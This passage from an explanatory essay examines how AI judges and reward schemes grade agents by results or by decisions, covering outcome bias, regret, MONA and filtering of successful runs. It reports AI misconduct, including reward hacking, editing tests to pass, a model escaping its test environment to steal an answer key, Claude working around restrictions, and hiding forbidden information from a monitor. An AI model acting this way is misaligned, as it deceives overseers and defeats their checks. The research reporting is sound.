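The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A wrong verdict earns no bonus because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Judges trained this way chose correctly more often than judges trained on verdicts alone.

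A lucky guess still earns 1 under this rule. Multiplying the verdict reward by a reward for reasons would reduce that to 0, but the result would depend more on checking the reasons accurately. Wang and colleagues tried several checks on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. The one they adopted, in which GPT-5 mini compared the critique's main points with the human reviewer's, was right 86% of the time. When the same model assessed critiques without a human critique for comparison, it was right only 49% of the time. With either check, multiplying the rewards would often give 0 to a judge whose verdict and reasons were both sound.

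People rarely write down their reasons, so Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the reward for comparisons without a human critique. This worked about as well as using human critiques for every comparison. Developers would still need some critiques from people who had judged well. A reviewer who had seen an agent's bad luck could pass outcome bias on to the model through written reasons as easily as through a grade.

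### Keeping the result from the judge

A developer can hide a result from an AI judge more easily than a court can hide an accident from jurors. The developer can leave the result out of the prompt, and start a new session if it has already appeared in the current one. Christian and Mazor's Self-Blinding method uses this approach by having a model ask a fresh copy of itself to evaluate a decision without the information that might bias it. They tested the method on discrimination and on flattery of users, where the biasing information is something other than a result.

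Evidence from agents suggests that timing also matters. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, studied what agents do when a user complains about correct work. Before reading the complaint, the agent wrote down its main claims, the evidence for each and how confident it was. Bui took the idea from advice that people record their reasons for a decision before they learn how it turned out.

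In one set of code reviews, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite normally gave up correct work after 28% of mistaken complaints, and Gemini 4.0 Argon after 9%. Both figures fell to zero when the record was written before the agent read the complaint. Writing the same record afterward gave very little of that benefit. Telling the agent to stand firm protected correct work but also made the agent reject valid criticism.

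When the agents reviewed professional reports, the record lowered mistaken reversals for four of the five models but raised them from 0% to 7% for Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest. A complaint also differs from a result because it may be wrong, and these agents were defending their own work rather than grading someone else's.

Still, a developer could use the same order for grading. The judge would grade the decision and record its reasons before seeing the result. It would then grade the decision again and say whether the result revealed anything that the agent had known or should have checked. Comparing the two grades would show how much the result had changed the judge's assessment and why. Bui's findings give some reason to expect the first grade to limit that change, but none of these studies tested this on judges.

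Hiding correct answers from AI judges has a drawback as well as a benefit. *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests AI judges on 3,808 cases of agents using software tools, reports that showing judges the correct answer had mixed effects. A weak judge may need the answer to notice a mistake, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers sometimes did.

With long runs, it's also hard to decide what to hide. Removing the final result leaves many smaller results in the log, because every response from a website or database shows how the previous step turned out. To judge whether the tenth step was sensible, the developer would have to cut the log just before the response to that step. Judging a 50-step run this way would take 50 assessments, and none of them could use later events to see what the agent had overlooked.

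## When grading results teaches good decisions, and when it teaches luck

Judging each step of a 50-step run without seeing what happened later would take 50 separate assessments, which is a lot of work. A developer could instead grade only the final result, since good and bad luck should average out over the thousands of attempts a model makes in training. This works for some kinds of grade but fails for others, even with unlimited attempts.

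### Thirty-six spins of the wheel

Suppose a model faces the choice in the prize letter, $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and its reward is the money it wins. A single spin is poor evidence about the gamble. The standard deviation of its payments is

$300 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = $120

which is three times the $40 that separates the two options on average. But the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of spins:

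typical error after n spins = $120 / √n

After nine spins the typical error is $40, as large as the difference the model has to learn. After 36 spins it is $20, and the average is above $200 about 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning relies on the same arithmetic, but it adjusts the model before the average is finished. Each attempt moves the model toward choices that earned more than usual, and over many attempts the effects of lucky and unlucky spins cancel out. The model learns to gamble, which is the better decision, even though only its results were graded.

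The closer the options are in average value, the more spins this takes. If the certain prize were $236, the gap would be $4 and it would take 3,600 spins to reach the same reliability. Rare disasters are a harder case. Suppose a shortcut saves an agent $1 each time but costs $10,000 once in 1,000 uses, for an average loss of $9 per use. There is a 90% chance that 100 uses will include no disaster, in which case the agent will learn to take the shortcut.

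### Grades that leave out the amounts

Developers often score a model 1 for success and 0 for failure, rather than by the amount won. If any prize counts as a success, the certain $200 succeeds every time and the gamble 80% of the time, so the model learns to take the $200. That is the worse choice, and more attempts only strengthen the preference for it. If success means winning at least $250, the certain $200 never succeeds, so the model learns to gamble however poor the odds.

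Comparisons have the problem already seen with simulated results: they record how often a choice wins but not by how much. If a rater always prefers the larger payment, the gamble beats the $200 in 80% of comparisons, so under the Bradley–Terry formula its reward is 1.39 points higher. Now change the gamble so that losing costs $10,000. Its expected value falls to

0.8 × $300 − 0.2 × $10,000 = −$1,760

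but it still wins 80% of comparisons, and its reward is still 1.39 points higher.

| What the grade records | Certain $200 | Gamble, losing pays $0 | Gamble, losing costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average money | $200 | $240 | −$1,760 |
| Share of attempts that win a prize | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of comparisons won against the $200 | – | 80% | 80% |

If losing pays nothing, success rates lead to the wrong choice and comparisons lead to the right one. If losing costs $10,000, the reverse is true. The raters make no mistake in either case, since $300 is better than $200. With a million more comparisons, we could estimate the 80% more precisely, but we still wouldn't know the size of the loss.

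### When a win of 11 looks like a win of 9

Knox and colleagues prove that a reward model can fail even when it sees the results and learns separate rewards for winning, losing and the certain prize, which the agent then weighs by their odds. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risk is worth taking, because its expected value is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. If the win were 9, the expected value would be −0.5 and the agent should play safe.

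A rater who compares results without error prefers the win to the safe option, and the safe option to the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. Both sets of rewards therefore fit the comparisons perfectly, however many the developer collects. A developer who settles on 9 will train the agent to make the wrong choice.

The proof assumes that the rater looks only at the reward collected in each clip, never errs, and sees one result at a time. If the rater sometimes errs or sees several results at once, the ratings can provide the missing information.

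Raters' errors help show how far apart two results are in value, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters err more often when the values are close. If rewards are measured in tens, so that the win is 1.1 and the loss is −1, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the win to the safe option 75% of the time and the safe option to the loss 73% of the time. The first figure is higher, so the win is larger than the loss and the risk is worth taking. If the win were 0.9, the first figure would be 71%, which is lower than the second.

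This way of learning amounts is fragile. Reliably telling 75% from 73% takes about 4,000 comparisons of each pair. The method also requires raters' mistakes to follow the formula, so a rater who errs from tiredness, or who takes special care over large sums, will distort the inferred amounts. More careful raters can even make the estimates worse, because a rater who never makes mistakes reveals only the order.

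Asking raters about whole gambles is more direct. A rater who must choose between nothing and an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 has to weigh the amounts, and the answer changes if the win drops to 9. Knox and colleagues connect this to the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which preferences among lotteries give the relative values of outcomes as well as their order, which is all that preferences among the outcomes themselves can give. They note that Skalse and colleagues changed the learning problem in this way, so that each comparison is between two distributions of results.

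Judgments of regret, which measure how far a choice falls short of the best one, also avoid the problem. With a win of 11, an error-free rater prefers both risky clips, winning and losing, to the safe clip. With a win of 9, the rater prefers the safe clip to both. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds generally, because only the best choices have zero regret, so the top-ranked clips reveal every best action. The deterministic version of regret, which still includes luck, has the same weakness as adding up rewards.

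But the extra information in these judgments has to come from the rater. To prefer the losing risky clip, the rater must already know that a win was worth 11 and not 9, and have done the arithmetic. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less able to recognise the best choice in fields they know less well. A rater who can't estimate the odds that a software repair will work can't judge the repair's regret either, but can still see whether the software runs.

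### Judgments of decisions used as rewards

The opposite mismatch occurs when raters judge decisions and the training method treats their answers as judgments of results. It may be common, since regret predicted people's choices in the delivery-van task better than partial return did. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023).

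In this case, the method learns approximately regret with the sign reversed, called the optimal advantage. The best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores less. The developer mistakes these scores for rewards and trains the agent to maximize their total.

If the scores are exact, the mistake does no harm. The highest possible total is 0, and the agent can reach it only by choosing the best action every time. The agent also learns faster than it would from the true rewards, because each score already includes any long-run loss from the action.

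Learned scores are never exact, though, and they can all be too high or too low together. If they are too high, the agent may never finish, like the delivery van that could earn money by never arriving. If they are too low, even the best steps score below zero, and an agent that should keep monitoring a server will look for a way to stop.

The 2023 paper tested this explanation with simulated raters in 90 small grid worlds. In 1,080 training runs, the researchers compared an agent that maximised the total with one that took the highest-scoring action each time. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction the explanation predicts. In the other two, both agents were close to perfect.

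One remedy is to add steps after the end of each task that are always worth 0, which gives the scores a fixed point. This moved the best scores only part of the way to 0. Subtracting the highest score in each situation removed the problem completely in the grid worlds. The researchers still advise against this subtraction in practice, because if raters had been judging results, it could change which behaviour comes out best.

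The paper also reinterprets ordinary chatbot training. Developers usually train a model to maximise the score of its next answer, as if the conversation stopped there. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since one answer affects the next. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, because raters who thought ahead have already included the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation. The code and the trained model are the same under either interpretation. The grid worlds provide no evidence on whether chat raters do think ahead.

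### A regret formula for language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, build regret into the training method itself. Their formula for one step of an answer is

regret = V*(text so far) − Qμ(text so far, next step)

V* is the value of continuing as well as possible. Qμ is the value of taking the next step and then continuing as μ would, where μ is the model that wrote the answer. Earlier versions of regret assumed perfect choices after that step. This version also counts against a step the mistakes μ is likely to make later, so an elegant proof strategy scores badly if μ usually can't finish the proof.

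The method beat DPO, which trains directly on comparisons, in most tests. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won 60.1% of its match-ups after regret training and 44.5% after DPO. But it won 63.9% after KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels and doesn't use regret. On mathematics problems from MATH, the regret method scored 65.5%. The paper gives two DPO scores for that test, 56.7% and 63.7%, so the advantage could be about nine points or about two.

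These results don't show that the method teaches good decisions as distinct from good outcomes, because neither training set rewarded a sound choice that turned out badly. For mathematics, Kim and colleagues labelled a solution as preferred if its final answer was right, so they were grading results. The chat preferences were synthetic.

Kim and colleagues also argue that people often prefer a choice with a lower payoff if the alternative could easily have gone wrong. Baron and Hershey's students partly fit this pattern. They favoured the certain $200, but they also gave lower ratings to the gambler who lost. The method itself favours known success, because it tends to score a solution that ends in a verified answer above the same solution cut off before the end. Kim and colleagues regard this as a realistic feature of human judgment and an aid to learning, but it is uncomfortably close to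 grading the same reasoning higher once the result is known.

### One grade at the end of a long task

Averaging gets harder when a single result has to grade many decisions. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that under certain conditions the information a result carries about a decision shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between them. To tell a good version of a step from a bad one, a developer needs at least this many graded runs:

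n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^d × Δ²)

- d is the number of steps between the decision and the result.
- Δ² measures how differently the good and bad versions leave the work immediately afterwards.
- η, between 0 and 1, is the most of that difference that can survive each later step.
- ε is the total error rate the developer will accept.

The difference fades because later steps can fix a bad start or ruin a good one. Suppose that at every step, work that is going well has a 5% chance of going wrong, and work that is going badly has a 5% chance of recovering. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. After 20 steps, only 1.5% of the original difference remains, and judging the early decision takes about 68 times as many runs as judging one just before the result.

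The formula can also be solved for how many steps back a given number of runs can reach. With a million runs and a Δ² of 0.1, the limit is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of runs adds fewer than seven steps when η is 0.9.

Making many attempts from the same point helps less than it appears to if the attempts share their luck. If 500 agents bet on the same spin, they all win or all lose, and the developer has seen one spin. Emadi uses a standard formula for such cases:

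effective number of attempts = W / (1 + (W − 1) × ρ)

where W is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.2, ten attempts are worth 3.6 independent ones and 500 are worth 5. Separately sampled continuations of one solution, like those used to label steps, needn't share luck in this way, but they can share a blind spot. If the model always misreads the same clause in a contract, every continuation will contain the error, and no amount of averaging will remove it.

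Under the theory, the result of a long task can still be good evidence. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone and decide the result alone, so η is close to 1 however many steps follow. Emadi also cites work by Jia and colleagues (2025) in which training on results needs at most moderately more data than training on steps, provided the data covers the possible situations well enough. Emadi's model doesn't meet that condition, because the coverage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task.

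The bound also applies to a learner that must judge a step from results alone. But a language model can read the steps and apply what it learned from other problems. The error-finding model that Fan, Cong and colleagues trained on final verdicts learned to locate wrong lines in this way, which shows that result-only training can work for long reasoning.

Where the signal fades, intermediate checks restore it, because a decision then has to be traced only to the next check. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage production line with 10,000 tested items, the final test can detect the effect of a decision made up to about 47 stages earlier, so one check in the middle is enough. If every stage blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks work best.

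Adding up the grades from many checks can also overstate an agent's performance when one error ruins the work. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps, so its total grade is nearly perfect, but it completes only 37% of its runs without an error.

### Copying the runs that worked

A simpler way to learn from results is to collect many runs and train a model to imitate the successful ones. Suppose 100 agents took the certain $200 and 100 gambled, of whom 80 won $300. If a developer keeps every run that won a prize, 80 of the 180 runs, or 44%, are gambles. Keeping only the best results, the $300 prizes, leaves only the 80 gambles. A model trained on those runs learns to gamble every time, even in the version where losing costs $10,000, because the data excludes the 20 agents who lost.

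*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) identifies the same fault in methods that label each run with its total reward and later ask the model to act as if it were earning a high total. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles. Two thirds of the runs with a reward of 1 used the reliable action, and the rest used a gamble that happened to give 1. Even with infinite data, a model asked for a reward of 1 would therefore gamble a third of the time.

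According to *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), these methods became popular mainly for settings where actions have predictable effects and the data comes from near-experts. The paper describes one proposed fix, which groups similar runs and labels each with its group's average result. In the prize example, all 100 gamblers would be labeled $240 instead of $300 or $0, which restores the averaging. But the groups must reflect what the agents chose, because a group made up of winners would average $300 and its label would again reflect luck.

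*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that imitating successes is a cautious way to improve a model, and it traces the trouble with luck to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the developer wants. In the prize example, if any prize counts as success, imitating successful runs makes the model gamble less, which is right for someone who only needs to win something. Imitation weights each choice by how often it succeeds, so each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 0.8. The model's share of gambles falls from 50% to 44% after one round, 39% after two, and about 10% after ten.

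For someone who wants the most money, the developer can set the filter to keep every $300 run and two thirds of the $200 runs, so that a run's chance of staying in the data is proportional to its prize. That leaves 80 gambles and about 67 certain prizes, which raises the share of gambles to 55%. When the filter matches the goal, the main weakness is that learning is slow, especially when choices have little influence on success.

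### Selecting for good decisions within successful runs

Even a well-matched filter keeps or discards whole runs. A successful run of several hundred steps can contain many poor decisions, and a model that imitates the run learns those too.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) examined agents' runs on a standard collection of coding tasks, where developers keep a run if its final code passes the tests. Of the runs kept, 7.6% from one model and 9.3% from another had passed by accident after using all 100 allowed steps without finishing normally.

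*Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such differences matter. The researchers scored 155,144 successful coding runs without using the runs' results. They looked at signs such as whether the agent narrowed its search, whether its actions matched its stated intentions, and whether it tried something new after an error. In one pair of runs that fixed the same bug, the better-scored run took 36 steps and the other took 73, many of them spent interrupting stuck commands. The researchers then trained copies of one model on different sets of 1,024 successful runs and tested the copies on 500 software problems.

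| Training runs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Random successful runs | 24.8% |
| Shortest successful runs | 24.2% |
| Successful runs with the lowest process scores | 21.8% |
| Successful runs with the highest process scores | 27.6% |
| Successful runs chosen by an AI judge | 28.4% |

Imitating the worst-scored successes made the model less capable than it was before this training. The gap between the models trained on top-scored and random runs was 14 problems out of 500, but Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could account for it. The gap of 29 problems between the top and bottom sets is harder to attribute to chance. Results also affected the scores indirectly, because the researchers kept only signs that tended to favour passing runs over failing runs on the same task.

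Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, selected individual decisions instead of whole runs. They collected 350 runs in which an agent trained another AI model and substantially improved it. An AI judge then assessed each decision on three points: whether the agent had read the evidence correctly, whether its choice suited its goals and constraints at the time, and whether it had carried the choice out properly. The judge was told that eventual success doesn't make a decision good and that a failed command doesn't make it bad. Even in these successful runs, it found problems in 7.6% of decisions.

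The researchers then trained the agent to imitate only some of its messages, but let it read the full history. The score reflects the quality of the models the agent later trained.

| Messages the agent imitated | Share of messages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | – | 36.6 |
| All | 100% | 45.6 |
| All except those with failed commands | 88% | 45.1 |
| Those most important to completing the task | 77% | 43.2 |
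| Those with only well-judged decisions | 76% | 48.2 |

Imitating successful runs produced most of the gain. Selecting by decision quality added another 2.6 points. Dropping messages because a command had failed, which amounts to grading each step by its immediate result, added nothing. The step-importance method kept almost the same amount of material as the decision-quality method but scored five points lower, so training on less material doesn't explain the benefit of selecting by decision quality.

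The judge could see how each decision turned out, and every run had ended well, so hindsight may have led it to rate decisions too highly. The judge was also the same model as the agent before training. Zheng and colleagues report that the trained agent's decisions passed their quality assessment 96% of the time, compared with 87% after training on everything. The higher task score is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the judge.

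*From Patches to Trajectories* goes furthest in controlling the decisions. It starts from the fix a human developer wrote and works out which facts any solver would have to discover first. An AI system then assembles runs that uncover those facts in a sensible order. Because the method starts from the answer, a run might use hindsight and open the right file for no reason the agent could have had. The method therefore rejects an edited step if it mentions a file the agent hasn't yet seen or draws a conclusion the evidence so far doesn't support. Without that check, the trained model's success rate fell from 50.4% to 43.2%.

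Ordinary filtering by test results produced a model that solved 39.6% of the problems, and the full method improved on this by 10.8 percentage points. With the same number of training runs, the gain was only 2.8 points. Most of the 10.8-point gain came from hard tasks on which unaided agents had never passed the tests, so ordinary filtering yields no training runs from them. The 2.8-point gain is the better estimate of what good decisions add, and repeated comparisons give it some support. With equal numbers of runs, the method did better than ordinary filtering in all eight combinations of student model, teacher model and test, by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

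All three studies still used only successful runs. In the gamble, discarding the 20 losers would lose little information, because they made the same choice as the 80 winners. In longer tasks, the discarded runs include those in which an agent chose well, had bad luck and responded sensibly but still failed. A model trained only on successes is therefore trained on few examples of how to behave in that situation.

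## Which kind of judgment better guides capable agents

Methods that learn from successful runs need a reliable test of success. A coding agent can pass its tests by fixing the bug, but it may also be able to pass by editing the tests. A developer who keeps every passing run will keep both kinds. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a flaw in the test, because an agent that exploits the flaw passes every time.

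This is the main reason some researchers want to train agents on judgments of their decisions. Others reply that people are poor judges of decisions they don't understand, and that a good check on the result is harder to game. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an agent can more easily game the test of the result or fool the judge of the decision in a given task.

### What a measure of results leaves out

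Stuhlmüller and Byun made an early case for judging decisions, which they call supervising process, in *The spectrum* (2022), from the research organisation Ought. They point out that the results of some tasks, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades, arrive too late to train on. They also worry that a measured result is only a proxy for what people want, so a system that is good enough at raising the measure will eventually do so in ways people would reject, perhaps by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

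People sometimes trust a plan without having seen how similar plans turned out. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

A decision's harm may appear long after the result that raters score. Suppose an agent has to cut a company's storage bill and deletes the old backups. The bill falls that month, so a rater who judges the result gives the agent full marks. The company may lose data three years later, or never if no disk fails. Someone who reads the agent's log can object to the deletion on the first day.

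Many measures also leave out how the agent got the result. If the man's assistant obtains the $300 prize by lying to the organisers about where the ball landed, grading by dollars won would score the lie above an honest loss. Most people would object to the lie even if nobody found out about it. A developer could add a penalty for lying, but somebody would have to check what the assistant said, which means judging its conduct.

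Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases of this kind, in which the company's model Claude worked around restrictions to get tasks done. Anthropic reports that the cases had minimal real-world impact, so raters who graded by harm would have missed most of what was wrong with them, and raters who graded by task completion could have rewarded them.

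### Reward hacking in 2026

Developers of leading models still find reward hacking in their own training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments, which each combine a task with tools and grading. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

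A model can game a grade for good conduct just as it can game a grade for good results. One of the February hacks exploited a reward that Anthropic had meant to encourage honesty. The model raised its score by piling on disclaimers and caveats.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when developers don't remove such flaws. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. It had never done this before the extra training. Yet it appeared to behave well when there was no obvious grader, so routine behavioural tests could easily have missed the problem.

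Because Qi and colleagues chose environments for their flaws, their experiment shows what a lot of reward hacking can cause but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training causes it. Reward hacking also doesn't always spread to worse behaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports a case where it didn't, and lists three measures that worked in an earlier Anthropic study: preventing the hacking, giving the model varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to break rules in general.

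### Acting on an overseer's approval

Paul Christiano, first author on the Atari experiments, proposed in 2014 that an agent could do without a goal of its own. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, since Arthur only needs to predict his ratings.

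Christiano expects this design to fail gently. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, which Hugh will probably notice. An agent with the wrong goal, however, would pursue it as well as it could and would have a reason to hide the mistake.

The drawback is that Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can perform. At chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano replied that Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second, can use assistants and computers, and can judge much smaller steps. He was "cautiously optimistic" that this would make approval-directed agents as useful as other kinds, but listed the issue among his main worries.

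Hindsight can also spoil approval. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse. He believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the action that is really best and 0 to the other, Arthur expects these ratings:

- Cross: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- Stay: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur therefore crosses, although few people would accept a 1% chance of death to save time. Hugh used judge information, and his ratings left out the size of the loss.

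Christiano offers two remedies and suggests using both. Hugh can give a rating of 1 to the action that was best given what Arthur knew, so that the rating measures decision quality. Or he can keep rating with full knowledge but make the ratings reflect the stakes. If crossing a bridge that collapses scores −1,000, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so Arthur stays. Either kind of judgment can teach caution here, as long as judgments of results reflect how much was gained or lost.

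### Replacing later rewards with approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If an early step earns nothing but makes a large reward possible later, training makes the early step more common. Agents learn to plan this way, and they can also learn to cheat in stages. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, break the connection between early steps and later rewards. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works like this:

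1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or an AI model, predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to.
3. The agent receives any immediate reward for the action plus the overseer's approval.
4. Training makes the action more or less likely on the basis of that sum alone.
5. The process starts again with the next action, and nothing earned there counts toward the previous one.

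In a formula, the two methods choose actions to maximise different sums:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent would behave optimally if the overseer's approval were a perfect forecast of the later rewards that the best possible actions would earn.

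The method was tested on a programming task that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, could cheat at. The model first wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. An AI judge graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered different cases. The program was graded on the share of those tests it passed, and this grade counted ten times as much as the grade for the tests.

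One problem was to write a program that checks whether a triangle is isosceles. Suppose a model writes ten tests that all use isosceles triangles. The tests are correct, but a program that always answers "true" passes them all. Now suppose another model writes ten thorough tests, then a program that passes seven of them.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to the tests in ordinary training | Credit to the tests in MONA |
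|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| All isosceles | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, while MONA favours neither easy tests nor thorough ones, so thorough tests have to come from habits the model already had. The experimental results were consistent with this. Over ten training runs for each method, ordinary training earned a higher measured reward, but MONA produced better programs when the researchers checked them with tests the model hadn't written.

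In the second experiment, Gemini decided whether to approve invented loan applications. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

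After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but still passed the nationality on through its tone. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it credited a Welsh woman with a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and warned that an English woman had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The score of the model trained with MONA didn't change. It was about the highest possible without using nationality, though still lower than the cheating model's original score.

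The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide what it was doing, because the model still hid it in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality. But the experiment does show that a monitor can miss a forbidden use of information, which is worrying in itself.

The third experiment used a grid on which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box in the hole. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, an agent had to plan further ahead on its own to finish the task, which brought it closer to the planning distance at which agents began to cheat.

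### What approval costs and where it fails

The overseer must not base approval on what actually happened. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and the score it earned served as the approval. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality. For the same reason, they rule out labeling a solution's steps by completing the solution many times and counting the right answers.

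They also argue against showing raters simulated results, as *RLHS* does, at least for future systems much more capable than people. The two findings are compatible. If a shop chatbot makes a false claim in one conversation, the customer discovers it on learning what was in the box, but an agent that works in many steps can make the later result look good.

MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step. For example, a model can write a program that contains the expected answer to each test, and a chatbot can flatter a user in one reply. The evidence is also limited to a toy grid and two-step tasks that the researchers designed to make cheating possible. In another environment, where two agents bid at auctions, ordinary training never converged on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent, so the comparison was inconclusive.

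The loss in performance is harder to measure, because it consists of good strategies the agent never learns. The best-known example of such a strategy is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because an overseer would have disapproved of it. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because they considered them too weak and too rarely used for anything risky to justify the lost performance. Agents now do much more consequential work, so the case for using MONA may be stronger.

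### When the agent understands more than its overseer

Move 37 is also a good argument for grading results. The rules of Go determine who won, so a developer can grade the game without anyone understanding the move. If people had graded AlphaGo's moves one by one, they would have trained it to play more like them.

The same could happen in any field where agents become more capable than the people overseeing them. People who have to justify how they reached a decision tend to follow established practice, and raters who judge an agent's decisions may reward it for doing the same. Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results nearly always does better on any single measure. In computer vision and language, systems trained end to end outperformed systems that people had designed piece by piece.

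An overseer who can't follow the work is also easy to persuade. MONA removes the incentive to arrange later rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. This is a serious weakness when raters are short of time, like those who misjudged more than 40% of answers about passages they had three minutes to read.

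The Chinese company DeepSeek chose to reward results for similar reasons. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a model called R1-Zero to reason with a reward for right final answers and another for keeping to a set format. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training compared each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

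If four of the 16 solutions are correct and all follow the format, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct solutions more likely, whatever form it takes. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's.

Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid imitating human reasoning, because it can pass on human biases and keep a model from finding better methods. They also avoided learned reward models for these tasks, since models learn to exploit them in long training runs and retraining them takes substantial resources. That objection applies whether a reward model grades answers or steps. This is a reason to use a fixed rule instead of a learned judge, and a fixed rule can easily check final answers in mathematics.

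Ignoring the reasoning also left R1-Zero's hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. In the next version, Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but people preferred the text, so the developers accepted the loss for a quality that checking final answers didn't measure. For tasks such as writing, which had no reliable checker, they used reward models, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

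A formal proof is the clearest case for checking results. Suppose a team of agents writes a long proof in a language that a computer can check. A proof checker confirms that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so no rater has to follow the argument, and it doesn't matter whether the agents found a line by insight or by trying things at random. People only have to confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem is supposed to mean. But the check doesn't show how the agents behaved while they worked, such as whether they used a computer without permission.

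### Which verdict counts as what people want

Suppose nobody is trying to fool the rater. She gives a low grade to the man who gambled and lost, then says that luck shouldn't count. A developer has to decide whether to train on her grade or her stated principle.

Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that chooses the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection". By that standard, the principle that results shouldn't affect how decisions are judged is the better guide. Most of the students Baron and Hershey asked said that results shouldn't affect the grades they gave decisions, so a developer who corrects for outcome bias gives those raters what they say they want. *Process Orientation*, an essay about judging people at work, applies the principle by recommending going through as many of a colleague's decisions as possible and asking whether each was right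 given what the person knew and could do at the time.

But many people don't hold that principle. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, only about 6% said that results shouldn't count. Correcting everyone's grades on the grounds that this reflects the raters' own values would overrule most of them.

It isn't clear how much the other 94% disagree. Some may have meant only that a bad result can reveal what the decision-maker knew. That gives no reason to mark down a decision because of an unlucky spin of a fair wheel. A developer could find out by showing raters the wheel's odds and asking whether the result should count. Those who still say it should hold a value that the developer can't dismiss as a mistake in reasoning.

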